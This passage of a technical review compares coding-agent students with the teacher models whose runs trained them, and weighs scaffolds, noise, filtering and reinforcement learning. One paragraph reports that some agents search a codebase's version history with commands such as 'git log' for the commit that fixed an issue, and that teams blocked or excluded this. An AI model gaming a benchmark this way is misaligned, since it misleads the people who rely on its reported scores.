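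Neither stage filtered runs by success. The first had no test results to filter by, and in the second the team kept failures because the set was small. The filters instead removed runs with empty patches, repeated tool errors and similar faults. Without a success filter, there is little reason to expect the student to do better than the teacher's average run, so it's notable that the student came this close.

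Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, released 207,489 runs in nine programming languages. About half came from MiniMax-M2.5, which writes out its reasoning before acting, and the rest from a second teacher, Qwen3.5-122B, with that reasoning turned off. The student, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, learned both styles and can switch between them. It did best without written reasoning, resolving 61.7% of SWE-bench Verified, 57.1% of SWE-bench Multilingual and 36.8% of SWE-bench Pro in a multilingual version of SWE-agent. The same team measured the second teacher at 68.3% on Multilingual and 53.6% on Pro.

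This project also gives some evidence on learning from two teachers. A version of the student trained only on Qwen's runs scored 60.6%, 51.3% and 34.3% on the three benchmarks in the same scaffold. Adding MiniMax's runs improved all three scores, with the largest gain on Multilingual. But it also roughly doubled the training data, so the gains may come from having more data rather than a second teacher. Even with both sets of runs, the student scored well below Qwen3.5-122B on the two benchmarks where the team had tested that teacher.

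### Student and teacher scores

The gap below is the student's score minus the teacher's, in percentage points. All scores are for single attempts, on SWE-bench Verified unless the first column names another benchmark.

| Study | Teacher | Teacher score (%) | Student score (%) | Student's scaffold | Gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Pan and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0† | 20.6 | OpenHands | −32.4 |
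| Pan and colleagues, Lite | GPT-4o | 22.0† | 15.3 | OpenHands | −6.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, 5,016 runs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.2† | 40.2 | SWE-agent | −18.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, 500 runs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6† | 28.2 | SWE-agent | −5.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, 500 runs | GPT-4o | 23.0† | 28.2 | SWE-agent | +5.2 |
| Shen and colleagues, 64,000-token limit | GLM-4.5-Air | 57.4 | 51.7 | SWE-agent | −5.7 |
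| Song and colleagues, imitation only | MiniMax-M2 | 68.4* (M2.1) | 57.8 | R2E-Gym | −10.6 |
| Song and colleagues, imitation only | GLM-4.6 | 66.2* (GLM-4.7) | 57.8 | R2E-Gym | −8.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.1* | 64.0 | OpenHands | −9.1 |
| Ludwig and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 69.6† | 62.2 | OpenHands | −7.4 |
| Ludwig and colleagues, no code execution | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 59.4 | 57.7 | OpenHands | −1.7 |
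| Ahmad and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2* | 61.7 | SWE-agent | −18.5 |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | 72.0* | 61.7 | SWE-agent | −10.3 |
| Ahmad and colleagues, Multilingual | Qwen3.5-122B | 68.3† | 57.1 | SWE-agent | −11.2 |
| Ahmad and colleagues, Pro | Qwen3.5-122B | 53.6 | 36.8 | SWE-agent | −16.8 |

\* The teacher's score comes from a different or unstated scaffold, or from a successor model.

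† The scaffold may match, but its version, limits or other settings may differ.

Scores from a developer's own scaffold probably make the gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Zhao's student look too wide. MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7 scored 74.0% and 73.8% in their developers' scaffolds, 5.6 and 7.6 points higher than Song and colleagues measured in R2E-Gym. Song and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3.2's 73.1% as a developer-scaffold score too. If DeepSeek-V3.2 lost as much in OpenHands, it would score about 66 or 67%, only two or three points above Zhao's student.

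The student's score is uncertain too. Ahmad and colleagues tested the Scale-SWE student in their own version of OpenHands and got 59.2% instead of 64.0%. That difference is about half the reported gap between the student and DeepSeek-V3.2. A student's reported lead of two or three points over its teacher would mean little unless the same team had tested both.

The SWE-Hero student had at most 100 rounds per task. If the teacher's 69.6% came from longer runs, part of the 7.4-point gap between them is due to that limit.

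The student and teacher may also have had different access to the answers. A codebase's version history can contain the later commit that fixed the issue, and some agents look for it with commands such as `git log`. Ludwig and colleagues deleted later commits from the training tasks and excluded this kind of cheating from their students' scores. Song's team blocked the commands. A teacher's score taken from elsewhere may have been measured without such precautions, which could inflate it. Access doesn't always help, though. When Song's team lifted the ban, their student's score fell from 61.4% to 58.4%, perhaps because it had never learned to use the history well.

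### Where students fall behind

The SWE-smith student fails more often by not finishing a run than by submitting a wrong patch. When it ends a run itself, its patch is correct 60% of the time, compared with 63% for its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If nearly all successes come from such runs, their overall scores of 40.2% and 58.2% imply that the student finished about 67% of its runs ($40.2/60$) and the teacher about 92% ($58.2/63$). If the student finished as often as the teacher and kept its 60% accuracy, it would score about 55%, closing most of the 18-point gap.

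Finishing more runs wouldn't help much, because the unfinished ones are probably on harder tasks. Many got stuck while the student was still looking for the fault or trying to reproduce it, before it had changed any source code. In most of its longest loops of repeated commands, the student opened one part of a file after another when a search would have been quicker. Runs with ten repetitions failed 89% of the time.

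Yang and colleagues tried to break these loops by changing the scaffold. After four file views in a row, or six repetitions of another command, the scaffold warned the student to try something else. If the repetition continued, the scaffold sampled the next action up to ten times until it got a different command. Repetition fell sharply, but the resolve rate dropped slightly, from 40.2% to 38.4%. The loops therefore look more like a symptom than a cause, since forcing a student to run a different command isn't enough to help it locate the bug.

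This student resolves more issues than its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only when the step limit is very low, and the advantage disappears once both models have enough steps to finish. The student trained only on successful runs, which may have taught it to submit early, whereas the teacher often takes extra steps to check its work. On issues that both models resolve, they take almost the same number of steps (24.8 for the student and 25.6 for the teacher). A developer with a tight budget might still prefer the student.

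SWE-Hero's results suggest that the student's weakness is more specific, because it trailed its teacher by more when both models could run code and tests. When neither could, the student trailed by 1.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of eight or nine issues out of 500 that could easily be chance, and by 2.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Benchmark | Model | Without execution (%) | With execution (%) | Gain |
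|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verified | Teacher | 59.4 | 69.6 | 10.2 |
| Verified | Student | 57.7 | 62.2 | 4.5 |
| Multilingual | Teacher | 44.3 | 54.7 | 10.4 |
| Multilingual | Student | 42.2 | 44.1 | 1.9 |

The student learned to read code and propose a fix nearly as well as the teacher, but it benefited much less from test results. One reason may be the training mix, which contained over 20 times as many runs without execution as with it. Another is that runs with execution are longer, typically 20 to 60 turns instead of 10 to 30, so a student has more chances to reach situations its training runs don't cover. Different turn limits could also explain some of the teacher's larger gain on Verified.

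Model size seems to explain less of the remaining gap. Ludwig and colleagues trained students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which resolved 52.7%, 60.8% and 62.2% of Verified. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters added only 1.4 points. A slightly larger student would probably not catch the teacher with the same data, though a much larger one might do better.

Students also fall further behind on harder or less familiar tasks. The Open-SWE-Traces student resolved 84% as many Multilingual issues as Qwen3.5-122B, but only 69% as many on SWE-bench Pro, where fixes are larger. Training on other languages helps. This student trained on eight languages besides Python and improved from 33.5% to 57.1% on Multilingual, whereas SWE-smith's Python-only training barely changed its student's score. Yet SWE-Hero-32B reached 44.1% after training only on Python runs, so a large and varied set of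 Python runs can also help with other languages.

Some students keep working after they have solved the task. At the start of reinforcement learning in SWE-Master, about 20% of the student's runs hit a limit before it submitted anything. When Song and colleagues tested the code it left, 24.3% of these runs had already resolved the issue. The student had kept writing and revising tests, sometimes stricter ones than the issue required. This is easier to fix than failing to find the bug, because the correct patch already exists.

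### Attempts to close the gap

Changing which runs the student imitates can improve its performance. Song's team compared a random sample of successful runs with runs on tasks that the teachers solved only some of the time. The second set raised the student's score from 54.2% to 57.8%. This fits the theory that easy tasks mostly teach a student to do what the teacher almost always does. The second set also excluded tasks that the teachers never solved, but those had no successful runs to contribute.

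Adding more runs helps less and less. SWE-Master's score began to level off beyond about 48,000 training samples. In the first stage of SWE-Hero's training, going from 4,000 to 150,000 tasks raised the 14-billion-parameter student from 42.1% to 49.1%, with the fastest gains at the start. The first stage was still useful preparation for the second, since the 32-billion-parameter student reached 62.2% with it and only 55.7% without it. None of these curves suggests that more runs from the same teacher would enable a student to surpass it.

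Developers can also show the student how to recover from its own mistakes. The teacher's successful runs contain few examples of this because the teacher seldom makes those mistakes. The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in their work on compounding errors. The student acts, sometimes taking turns with the teacher, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reaches. Developers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the student and repeat.

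In a coding run, the student might search the wrong part of a codebase for ten turns before the teacher takes over. If the teacher then fixes the bug, the student can train on the teacher's part of the run, which shows how to get from a poor position to a working patch, without imitating its own bad start. However, the teacher has to work on new runs every time the student changes, while ordinary imitation can reuse one fixed collection of runs.

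SCoRe, a related method, has the teacher correct the first error in a student's run. This makes sense if later mistakes follow from the first one. The failed attempt to break SWE-smith's loops also suggests correcting early, because a correction may come too late once a student is repeating commands. But the first error is hard to identify, since an unproductive search may be a mistake or a reasonable step that found nothing.

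Step Rejection Fine-Tuning trains the student on the good steps of failed runs, but it can't show the student how to finish those runs successfully. With DAgger, the teacher can demonstrate how to recover from a mistake, provided that it knows how. Both methods mainly teach the student to act more like the teacher at its best, so they could bring the student's performance considerably closer to the teacher's without giving the student a strategy that the teacher lacks.

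When Pan and colleagues mixed their student's own successful runs with the teacher's, the student's score on Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. Mixing runs this way doesn't have the same effect as correcting the student's mistakes.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require the student to agree with the teacher. The SWE-Master student attempted each problem four times and received a reward of 1 if its patch passed all the tests. Training then made the actions in its more successful attempts more likely. When a run reached the limit without finishing, Song's team submitted whatever code existed and gave half the usual reward if it worked. Ignoring such runs during training instead led to a steady fall in reward and eventually to collapse.

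The gain was 3.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter student and 5.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter one, which rose from 27.6% to 33.4%. The larger student also ran and edited code more often and used many more turns, with a peak between 120 and 140 of the 150 allowed. SWE-Hero's comparison suggests that imitation students lack roughly this behaviour, though Song and colleagues didn't test whether better use of execution caused the gain. At 61.4%, the larger student was still five to seven points behind its teachers' successors.

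The students can close that gap with extra attempts. Song's team sampled eight runs per issue and used a separate model, trained to predict test results, to choose one. This raised the imitation student to 70.2% and the student with reinforcement learning to 70.8%, both above the 68.4% that MiniMax-M2.1 reached in a single attempt. The comparison is no longer equal, though, because the larger model would presumably improve with eight attempts too.

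The number of tasks a model solves in several attempts matters more for producing the next round of training data than its single-attempt score, because developers can keep the successful runs and discard the rest. After reinforcement learning, the SWE-Master student solved 76.2% of Verified tasks at least once in eight attempts. It would be a better source of runs than its teachers only if they solved fewer tasks in the same number of attempts, or if it solved useful tasks that they missed.

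## Students specialised to a single codebase

Close knowledge of one codebase could give a student an advantage over a stronger teacher. Shen and colleagues tested this in SERA, a project of the Allen Institute for AI. They trained a separate student for each of three codebases and report that the student matched or exceeded its teacher on two of them. The lead is one or two percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from noise, and it appears only when both models work with a short context.

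### Training runs without bugs or tests

SERA starts from working code. A program picks a function and tells the teacher that a bug of some type lies downstream of it, although nobody has planted one. The teacher explores the code from there and usually finds something to change anyway, such as a missing edge case or an inaccurate comment. This first run produces a patch, $P_1$. A language model then describes the change as if it were a developer's request. In a second run, the teacher sees only this description and the original code, and has up to 115 steps to make the change again, producing a second patch, $P_2$.

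SERA's line-overlap check then gives the second patch a score:

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}.$$

If the first patch changes ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, $r$ is 0.6. Shen and colleagues call a run hard-verified when $r = 1$ and soft-verified when $r$ is between 0 and 1. Even $r = 1$ only shows that the teacher made the same change twice, and that change could be wrong.

The method grew out of a shortage of computing power, according to Dettmers (2026), a senior member of the team. The team had only 32 GPUs, too few to run tests on every candidate bug. It also noticed that the teacher, when given a vague bug report, often tidied the code instead of fixing anything, and that students learned well from those runs too. Dropping the real bugs meant that their supply no longer limited the data. With 51 bug types to suggest, a codebase of 1,000 functions can supply 51,000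 different starting prompts, far more than the number of usable real bugs in most projects.

### General training first

Before specialising, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 16,000 runs by GLM-4.5-Air from 121 codebases outside the benchmark. This is the student that trailed its teacher on SWE-bench Verified by 3.9 points at a context length of 32,000 tokens and by 5.7 at 64,000.

The gap between teacher and student was wider with a stronger teacher. GLM-4.6 resolved 60.8% at the shorter length, while its student resolved 49.5%. GLM-4.6 was 10 points better than the weaker teacher, but its student was only 3 points better than the weaker teacher's student.

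The student's score rose steadily with more training runs, from 33.5% with 400 to 46.6% with 16,000. Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to these scores and predict that the student would match GLM-4.5-Air at a cost of about $19,000 on their own hardware. At their cost per run, that is roughly 100,000 runs, about six times the largest training set behind the curve. The prediction is shaky because the paper gives two estimates, $15,000 and $47,000, for matching another model with an almost identical score, and also describes this student's performance as saturating.

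### One codebase at a time

For the specialists, the team chose the three codebases with the most tasks in SWE-bench Verified: Django (a web framework), SymPy, and Sphinx (a documentation generator). It took five snapshots of each, evenly spaced over the years the benchmark's tasks cover, and generated about 50,000 runs per codebase. Because of computing limits, each student trained on only 8,000 of them, 5,000 first runs and 3,000 second runs with an overlap of at least 0.5.

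| Codebase (tasks) | Context (tokens) | Student (%) | Teacher (%) | Gap | Standard error of gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Django (231) | 32,000 | 52.2 | 51.2 | +1.0 | 1.4 |
| SymPy (75) | 32,000 | 51.1 | 48.9 | +2.2 | 2.0 |
| Sphinx (44) | 32,000 | 37.1 | 43.5 | −6.4 | 4.0 |
| Django (231) | 64,000 | 56.6 | 58.6 | −2.0 | 0.9 |
| SymPy (75) | 64,000 | 48.0 | 56.0 | −8.0 | 2.8 |
| Sphinx (44) | 64,000 | 35.6 | 48.9 | −13.3 | 1.4 |

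Each score averages three evaluations of all the tasks. The SymPy lead amounts to five more successes in 225 attempts. Across the three codebases, the specialists and the teacher tie at the shorter context length, solving about 175 and about 174 of 350 tasks. At the longer length, the teacher solves about 199 and the specialists 182.

### How large the noise is

The standard errors in the table cover run-to-run noise, the variation in score when the same model attempts the same tasks again. If $s_S$ and $s_T$ are the standard deviations of the student's and teacher's three scores, then

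$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_S^2 + s_T^2}{3}}.$$

For Django at 32,000 tokens, the standard deviations are 1.64 and 1.80, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference. The student's lead on Django is smaller than this, and its lead on SymPy is about equal to the standard error for SymPy. At 64,000 tokens, the teacher's leads are all more than twice their standard errors. Three scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the evidence for the teacher's leads is clearly stronger.

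Shen and colleagues studied this noise more carefully than most teams do. Across 78 experimental conditions with three evaluations each, the standard deviation ranged from 0.5 to 3 points, with a median of 1.2. They advise distrusting any difference smaller than twice this typical deviation. They also estimate how many evaluations, each with its own random seed, a study needs to detect a given difference.

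| Difference to detect | Seeds needed, as printed | Seeds from the printed formula | Seeds if both models are noisy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | about 15 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 points | about 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 points | about 2 | 1 | 2 |

The printed seed counts are higher than those given by the accompanying formula, $n \approx (2 \times 1.2/\delta)^2$, where $\delta$ is the difference in points. The formula accounts for noise in only one model's score. Comparing two noisy models doubles the number of seeds needed, which brings it close to the printed figures. Either way, three seeds are too few to confirm a one-point lead.

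The paper lists the student's match with its teacher among its low-confidence results, citing a difference of 1.7 points and a ratio of 1.4. The Django scores differ by only 1.0 point, which makes the ratio about 0.9. Under the paper's rule, noise dominates when the ratio is below 1.

More seeds would not remove a second source of error, which is the choice of tasks. Django's 231 tasks are a sample of all the issues that a Django developer might meet. For a model that solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks in one attempt each, the standard error is

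$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p$ near one half, the standard error is 3.3 points on Django's 231 tasks and 5.8 points on SymPy's 75. Part of this error cancels when two models are compared on the same tasks. If the two models' outcomes differ on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the gap between their success rates is about $\sqrt{0.2/n}$, or 2.9 points for Django and 5.2 for SymPy. Averaging three evaluations lowers these figures somewhat. With one attempt per task, a one-point lead would need around 8,000 Django tasks to reach two standard errors.

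Selection also raises the students' scores. Shen and colleagues trained each specialist under three filter settings: no filter, a limit of 40 changed lines per patch, and that limit plus one on the length of tool outputs. They report the best score for each codebase. The 40-line limit alone did best on Django and SymPy, and the two limits together did best on Sphinx. Without a filter, the students scored 49.9%, 46.7% and 32.3%, all below the teacher. Even if the three settings were equally good, picking the highest Django score would inflate it by about one point, which is the student's entire lead.

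The specialists seem to have roughly matched their teacher on Django and SymPy at the shorter context length. That is a good result for a 32-billion-parameter model with a 110-billion-parameter teacher, and generating 8,000 runs and training on them cost only about $1,500. But the results don't support the claim that the specialists exceeded their teacher, or, at 64,000 tokens, that they matched it.

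### Knowledge of the codebase, or thrift with context

Shen and colleagues attribute the students' success to what they learned about the codebase during training. A specialist holds that knowledge in its weights, whereas the teacher has to read the code during each run.

A student trained on 10,000 general runs scored 45.6% on Django, 4.3 points below even the specialist trained on unfiltered Django runs. In experiments that mixed Django runs with general ones, students did better when a larger share of the runs came from Django. Students trained only on general runs still scored below the teacher after 16,000 runs.

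SymPy fits the explanation less well. The general student had trained on no SymPy runs, yet it scored 48.9% there, the same as the teacher. The unfiltered specialist scored 46.7%, so specialising helped only with the right filter.

The specialists may also have learned to use less context. Most of the teacher's runs on these codebases were longer than 32,000 tokens, so a limit of that length must often cut the teacher off. The students trained within the same limit, and the filters removed runs with sprawling edits or very long tool outputs. A student could therefore match the teacher by using less context, without knowing the codebase any better. The 40-line limit helped on Django and SymPy, which fits this explanation, although it did not help general training.

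Either explanation predicts that the teacher will pull ahead of the students with a longer context, and it does. Doubling the context length raised the teacher's scores by 5 to 7 points on all three codebases. The Django student gained 4 points, while the other two students lost 3 and 1.5.

Shen and colleagues attribute the specialised students' weaker results at 64,000 tokens to training only at 32,000. That is probably part of the reason, but the general student was trained at the same length and still gained 5 points from the longer context. Training a specialist at 64,000 tokens would settle the question, but they don't report doing so.

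A developer with little hardware might prefer the student anyway. It runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, whereas the teacher needs four or eight unless it is compressed. Doubling the context length also nearly doubles the memory the context takes up.

### Strict, loose and absent checks

According to the filtering formula, a student surpasses a teacher of equal ability because failed runs are discarded. SERA appears to contradict this. Shen and colleagues trained students on second runs with four levels of required overlap, from none to complete, and on unchecked first runs. With up to 7,400 runs, the students all scored about the same.

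The paper's statistical test found no significant difference between the levels ($p = 0.066$), but with so few evaluations, such a test can easily miss a difference of a few points. The paper presents the 2.9-point spread in scores as fairly good evidence that the levels are equivalent. However, 2.9 points is more than twice the typical deviation, which the paper treats as a sign of a real effect elsewhere in the same analysis.

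SERA's check is also a poor stand-in for the filter in the formula, because it selects runs in which the teacher repeated itself. Shen and colleagues found that better-scoring models produce patches with more overlap, and that this relationship is very close across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified. This doesn't show that overlap separates good runs from bad ones when a single teacher is changing code that had no bug.

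Filtering by test results seems to help. Yang and colleagues compared sets of 100 to 1,600 successful SWE-smith runs with equally large sets of runs chosen at random, and students trained on the successful runs performed better.

An idea from Shen and colleagues could reconcile the two findings. They suggest that early in training, a student mostly learns to find its way around a codebase and to turn an intention into an edit, and that it can learn both from failed runs. Correctness may start to matter once the student has mastered those skills. At 7,400 runs, a general student scored 44%, well below its teacher's 50.5%, so the experiment can't show whether filtering out failed runs would help a student that had already caught up. It does show that a student can get most of the way to its teacher's score without this filtering.

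### Equal scores, unequal teachers

Teachers with similar scores can produce students with very different scores. GLM-4.5-Air and Claude 3.7 Sonnet perform about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Shen and colleagues used SERA to generate nearly 5,000 hard-verified runs from each teacher and trained a separate Qwen3-32B student on each set. The student trained on GLM-4.5-Air's runs resolved 38.5% of tasks, while the one trained on Claude's resolved 30.0%.

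The likely cause is the written reasoning in the runs. GLM-4.5-Air's reasoning is longer and more elaborate, and developers of proprietary models often hide the full text. Deleting the reasoning from 4,200 of GLM-4.5-Air's runs, leaving only the tool calls, lowered the student's score from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below the 24.4% that Qwen3-32B scores with no such training. Some of that loss may come from teaching a model that normally reasons in writing to stop doing so. The 23.0% comes from one evaluation, but an 18-point drop is far larger than the noise.

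This complicates the comparison between student and teacher. A student of a proprietary model may trail its teacher by a wide margin because the runs it was trained on leave out much of what made the teacher successful. A larger or better student trained on the same runs would have the same problem.

The starting model matters as well. In the SERA team's tests, Qwen 2.5 scored 32.6% after training on SWE-smith's runs, but the newer Qwen 3 scored only about 25%. Shen and colleagues suspect SWE-smith's designers unintentionally tuned their method to the older model, and warn that their own method may have the same weakness.

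### Public codebases as a stand-in for private ones

Companies would mostly want to specialise a model to private code, which neither teacher nor student has trained on. Django, SymPy and Sphinx are public, and both models had probably trained on them already.

Familiarity with a codebase can help a model considerably. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) disguised the codebases in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does, and models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The agents also took more actions on the disguised code, and more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code and locating the fault.

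This could bias the SERA comparison in either direction. If GLM-4.5-Air is already strong on Django, a specialist has less room to outperform it than on private code, so the experiment understates the benefit of specialising. But training on Django runs may also help the student reproduce fixes from its pretraining data, which wouldn't happen on new code.

A snapshot from late in the period would normally contain the fixes for earlier benchmark issues, even though the synthetic tasks don't draw on those issues or their solutions. If the teacher opened the fixed files, the student trained on runs that include the corrected code.

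SWE-smith's SymPy experiment avoided this by using one snapshot from just before January 2022 and testing only on the 22 SymPy tasks created after that date. Yang and colleagues planted 1,276 bugs in the snapshot and collected 700 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Further training on these runs raised their main 32-billion-parameter student from 33.3% to 42.4% on the 22 tasks but slightly lowered its general performance. A 7-billion-parameter student trained only on the SymPy runs scored 21.2%, compared with 13.6% for one trained on 700 runs from 100 codebases.

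The sample is very small. If Yang and colleagues ran each task three times, the larger student's gain is six extra successes in 66 attempts, and the standard error from the choice of tasks is about 10 points for each score. They also give no score for Claude on these tasks. The experiment therefore suggests that specialising helps a student, but it doesn't show whether specialising is enough to overtake the teacher.

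Dettmers goes further than the SERA paper and writes that with enough data the student exceeds the teacher on private code. A newsletter from Ai2 (2026) likewise recommends SERA to businesses whose data no public model has seen. The SERA paper's limitations section says that the team had no private codebase to test this on. It adds that any gains over the teacher are probably modest and likely to level off, and that once they do, switching to a stronger teacher would be a better use of money.

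Later work on private code supports the idea that training can instil useful knowledge of a codebase. In the largest study, *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) adapted Google's Gemini model to the company's internal code and compared it with ordinary Gemini in a blind trial with 29,000 developers. The adapted model needed 23% fewer iterations per turn, and about 17% more of its code survived. However, it had learned from records of human engineers' work, so there was no teacher model to surpass.

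Smaller studies had similar results. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) found that fine-tuning on two large proprietary codebases beat looking up the same information at run time, though it tested code completion, not agents. *CRAFT* (2026) trained an agent for business data analysis to work without the long descriptions of company data that such agents usually get in their prompts. The agent scored 9.6 points higher than a baseline that had them. This result bears directly on the claim about knowledge in weights, but the training also included reinforcement learning, which may account for part of the gain.

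How well a model learns a codebase depends strongly on the form of the training data. In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a library's source code reduced its success rate at using the library from 16.0% to 2.4%, while training on synthetic examples of the library in use raised it to 35.6%. Agent runs are closer to examples of use, which may be why SERA's specialists learned anything about Django.

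None of these studies compares a student with the model that produced its runs. *Learning to Commit* (2026) shows how a team could set up such a test. It adapts an agent to an internal codebase using the earlier part of the project's history and evaluates it on later changes, so the answers can't leak into the training data. The agent stores what it has learned in a memory, but the same chronological split would work for a student trained on a teacher's runs. To address the doubts about SERA, the team would also need to run both models at the teacher's full context length, choose any filters on separate tasks, and use far more than 75 issues.

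## Models trained on their own successful runs

Training a model on its own runs is the most direct test of whether a student can surpass its teacher, because any gain in the same scaffold is a gain over the teacher. In the trials below, the effect of imitating successful runs ranged from a 7-point loss to a 9-point gain. Reinforcement learning, which also uses failed runs, added 9 to 19 points on SWE-bench Verified and kept improving scores for many more rounds.

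### Two trials in SWE-Gym

Pan and colleagues ran one trial in OpenHands, where the model plans its own work. The teacher was a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained on runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it resolved 15.3% of SWE-bench Lite. It attempted each SWE-Gym task six times, and 868 of these roughly 14,600 runs succeeded. The team combined the successful runs with the 491 from GPT-4o and Claude and trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on them. The new model resolved 8.7% of Lite, about 20 fewer of the 300 issues than the teacher.

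A drop that large is probably not noise, and the filtering formula doesn't predict it. Pan's team suggests that a stronger starting model or a more advanced training method might have worked. The training mix may also have contributed. Almost two-thirds of the mix came from a model that repeated the same action three times in a row in 18% of its runs on Lite, and a run can contain such a loop and still succeed. Up to six of the added runs could also come from the same easy task.

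The second trial used MoatlessTools, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed stages such as finding the faulty code and editing it. Untrained models do much better there than in OpenHands. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model resolved 7% of Lite instead of 1%, and the 32-billion-parameter model resolved 19% instead of 3%. In each round, the model attempted 230 of the easier SWE-Gym tasks 30 times each at a high temperature. The team added the successes to the training set and fine-tuned the model on it.

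| Model | Round | Runs with no code change (%) | Resolved (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 7B | Start | 56.3 | 7.0 |
| 7B | 1 | 29.0 | 9.0 |
| 7B | 2 | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| 32B | Start | 24.3 | 19.0 |
| 32B | 1 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 32B | 2 | 9.7 | 19.7 |

The larger model solved two more of the 300 issues after the first round and no more after the second. Further rounds brought negligible gains for both model sizes.

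The smaller model improved because it submitted a change more often. Among runs that changed any code, it resolved 16% of tasks before training and 13% after two rounds. Some decline is natural, because the tasks where it previously submitted no change were probably harder. Still, the model seems to have learned to finish the workflow more than to fix bugs.

To keep easy tasks from supplying most of the training data, Pan's team used at most two successful runs per task, preferring those with the fewest model responses. The model trained on the capped data scored slightly better than one trained on every success, and training was faster. However, a very low cap leaves too little training data, and the cap of two limited the 230 tasks to at most 460 runs.

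Pan and colleagues attribute the larger model's stall to rejection-sampling fine-tuning and to the scaffold, which restricts what the model can do. Their use of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, may also have contributed. They used it on the 32-billion-parameter model to save computing power.

### Solutions the model finds but can't pick out

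The OpenHands student had plenty of room to improve without learning to solve any new task. On Verified, it solved 20.6% of tasks with one attempt, 37.8% with eight and 42.8% with 16.

Pan's team recovered part of this with their verifier, a fine-tuned Qwen model that predicts "yes" or "no" to whether a run succeeded. Its score for the run is

$$r = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

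Choosing among 16 runs raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified to 32.0%, about halfway between its single-attempt success rate and the share of tasks that at least one of the 16 runs solved. In MoatlessTools, two rounds of training added only 0.7 points to the larger model's score on SWE-bench Lite, while choosing among eight runs then raised it from 19.7% to 26.3%.

The student's own runs were much more useful for training the verifier than for training the student. With eight attempts, a verifier trained on a mixture of the student's and the teachers' runs reached about 27%, while one trained on the teachers' runs alone levelled off around 22%. Half of the verifier's training runs were failures, whereas the student had trained only on successes and so had no examples of what to avoid.

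### Nebius adds reinforcement learning

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) used both methods in turn on one model, so the methods' effects can be separated. The team, mostly from the cloud company Nebius, started with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which resolved 11.4% of Verified and often failed because it wrote badly formatted commands.

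For the imitation stage, the model attempted 7,249 tasks ten times each. The team then trained it for one pass over the 6,548 successful runs, excluding any step that had caused a formatting error. The score rose to 20.5%. Since formatting was the main weakness and the training targeted it, much of this gain probably came from learning to use the scaffold.

The team then switched to reinforcement learning, which repeats a short cycle:

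1. The current model attempts each of a few hundred tasks ten times.
2. Tests give each run a reward of 1 or 0, minus a penalty if the run took too many steps.
3. The training program compares each run with the other attempts at the same task.
4. It makes the actions in better-than-average runs more likely and those in worse-than-average runs less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. The updated model then produces new runs.

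The comparison in the third step gives run $i$ a weight, called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar{R}$ is the average over the ten attempts and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation. If two of ten attempts succeed, each success has a weight of $+2$ and each failure $-0.5$. If nine succeed, each success gets only $+0.33$, and the single failure gets $-3$.

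This also corrects the bias towards easy tasks. Under plain imitation, the task with nine successes has 4.5 times as much influence as the task with two. Here, the successes on the easy task have a total weight of 3, and those on the hard task have a total weight of 4. A task that the model always or never solves has no influence.

Training on failed runs teaches the model what to avoid. If an agent loops until it runs out of steps, this training gives those actions a negative weight, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning drops the run.

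Reinforcement learning uses fresh runs, so it trains the model on situations it reaches now rather than the ones an older version reached, which are what a fixed set of successes shows. DAgger does this too, but it needs a teacher to supply corrections. Fresh runs can also include successes on tasks that the model has only just become able to solve.

The runs have to come from the model being trained. Midway through training by Golubev's team, a software upgrade changed the sampling settings so that the model no longer produced its less likely tokens. Scores rose at first, then fell after 5 to 10 iterations, because the training formula still assumed unrestricted sampling. Performance recovered when the team removed the restriction.

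| Stage | Pass@1 on Verified (%) | Pass@10 on Verified (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 11.4 | 31.0 |
| Imitation of its own successes | 20.5 | 43.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 35.7 | 54.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 39.0 | 58.4 |

Reinforcement learning, which ran for more than 100 iterations, contributed 18.5 of the 27.6 points gained, about twice as much as imitation. The score began to level off during the first stage but rose again after the team doubled the context length and the turn limit and removed tasks that had become too easy or that the model had never solved.

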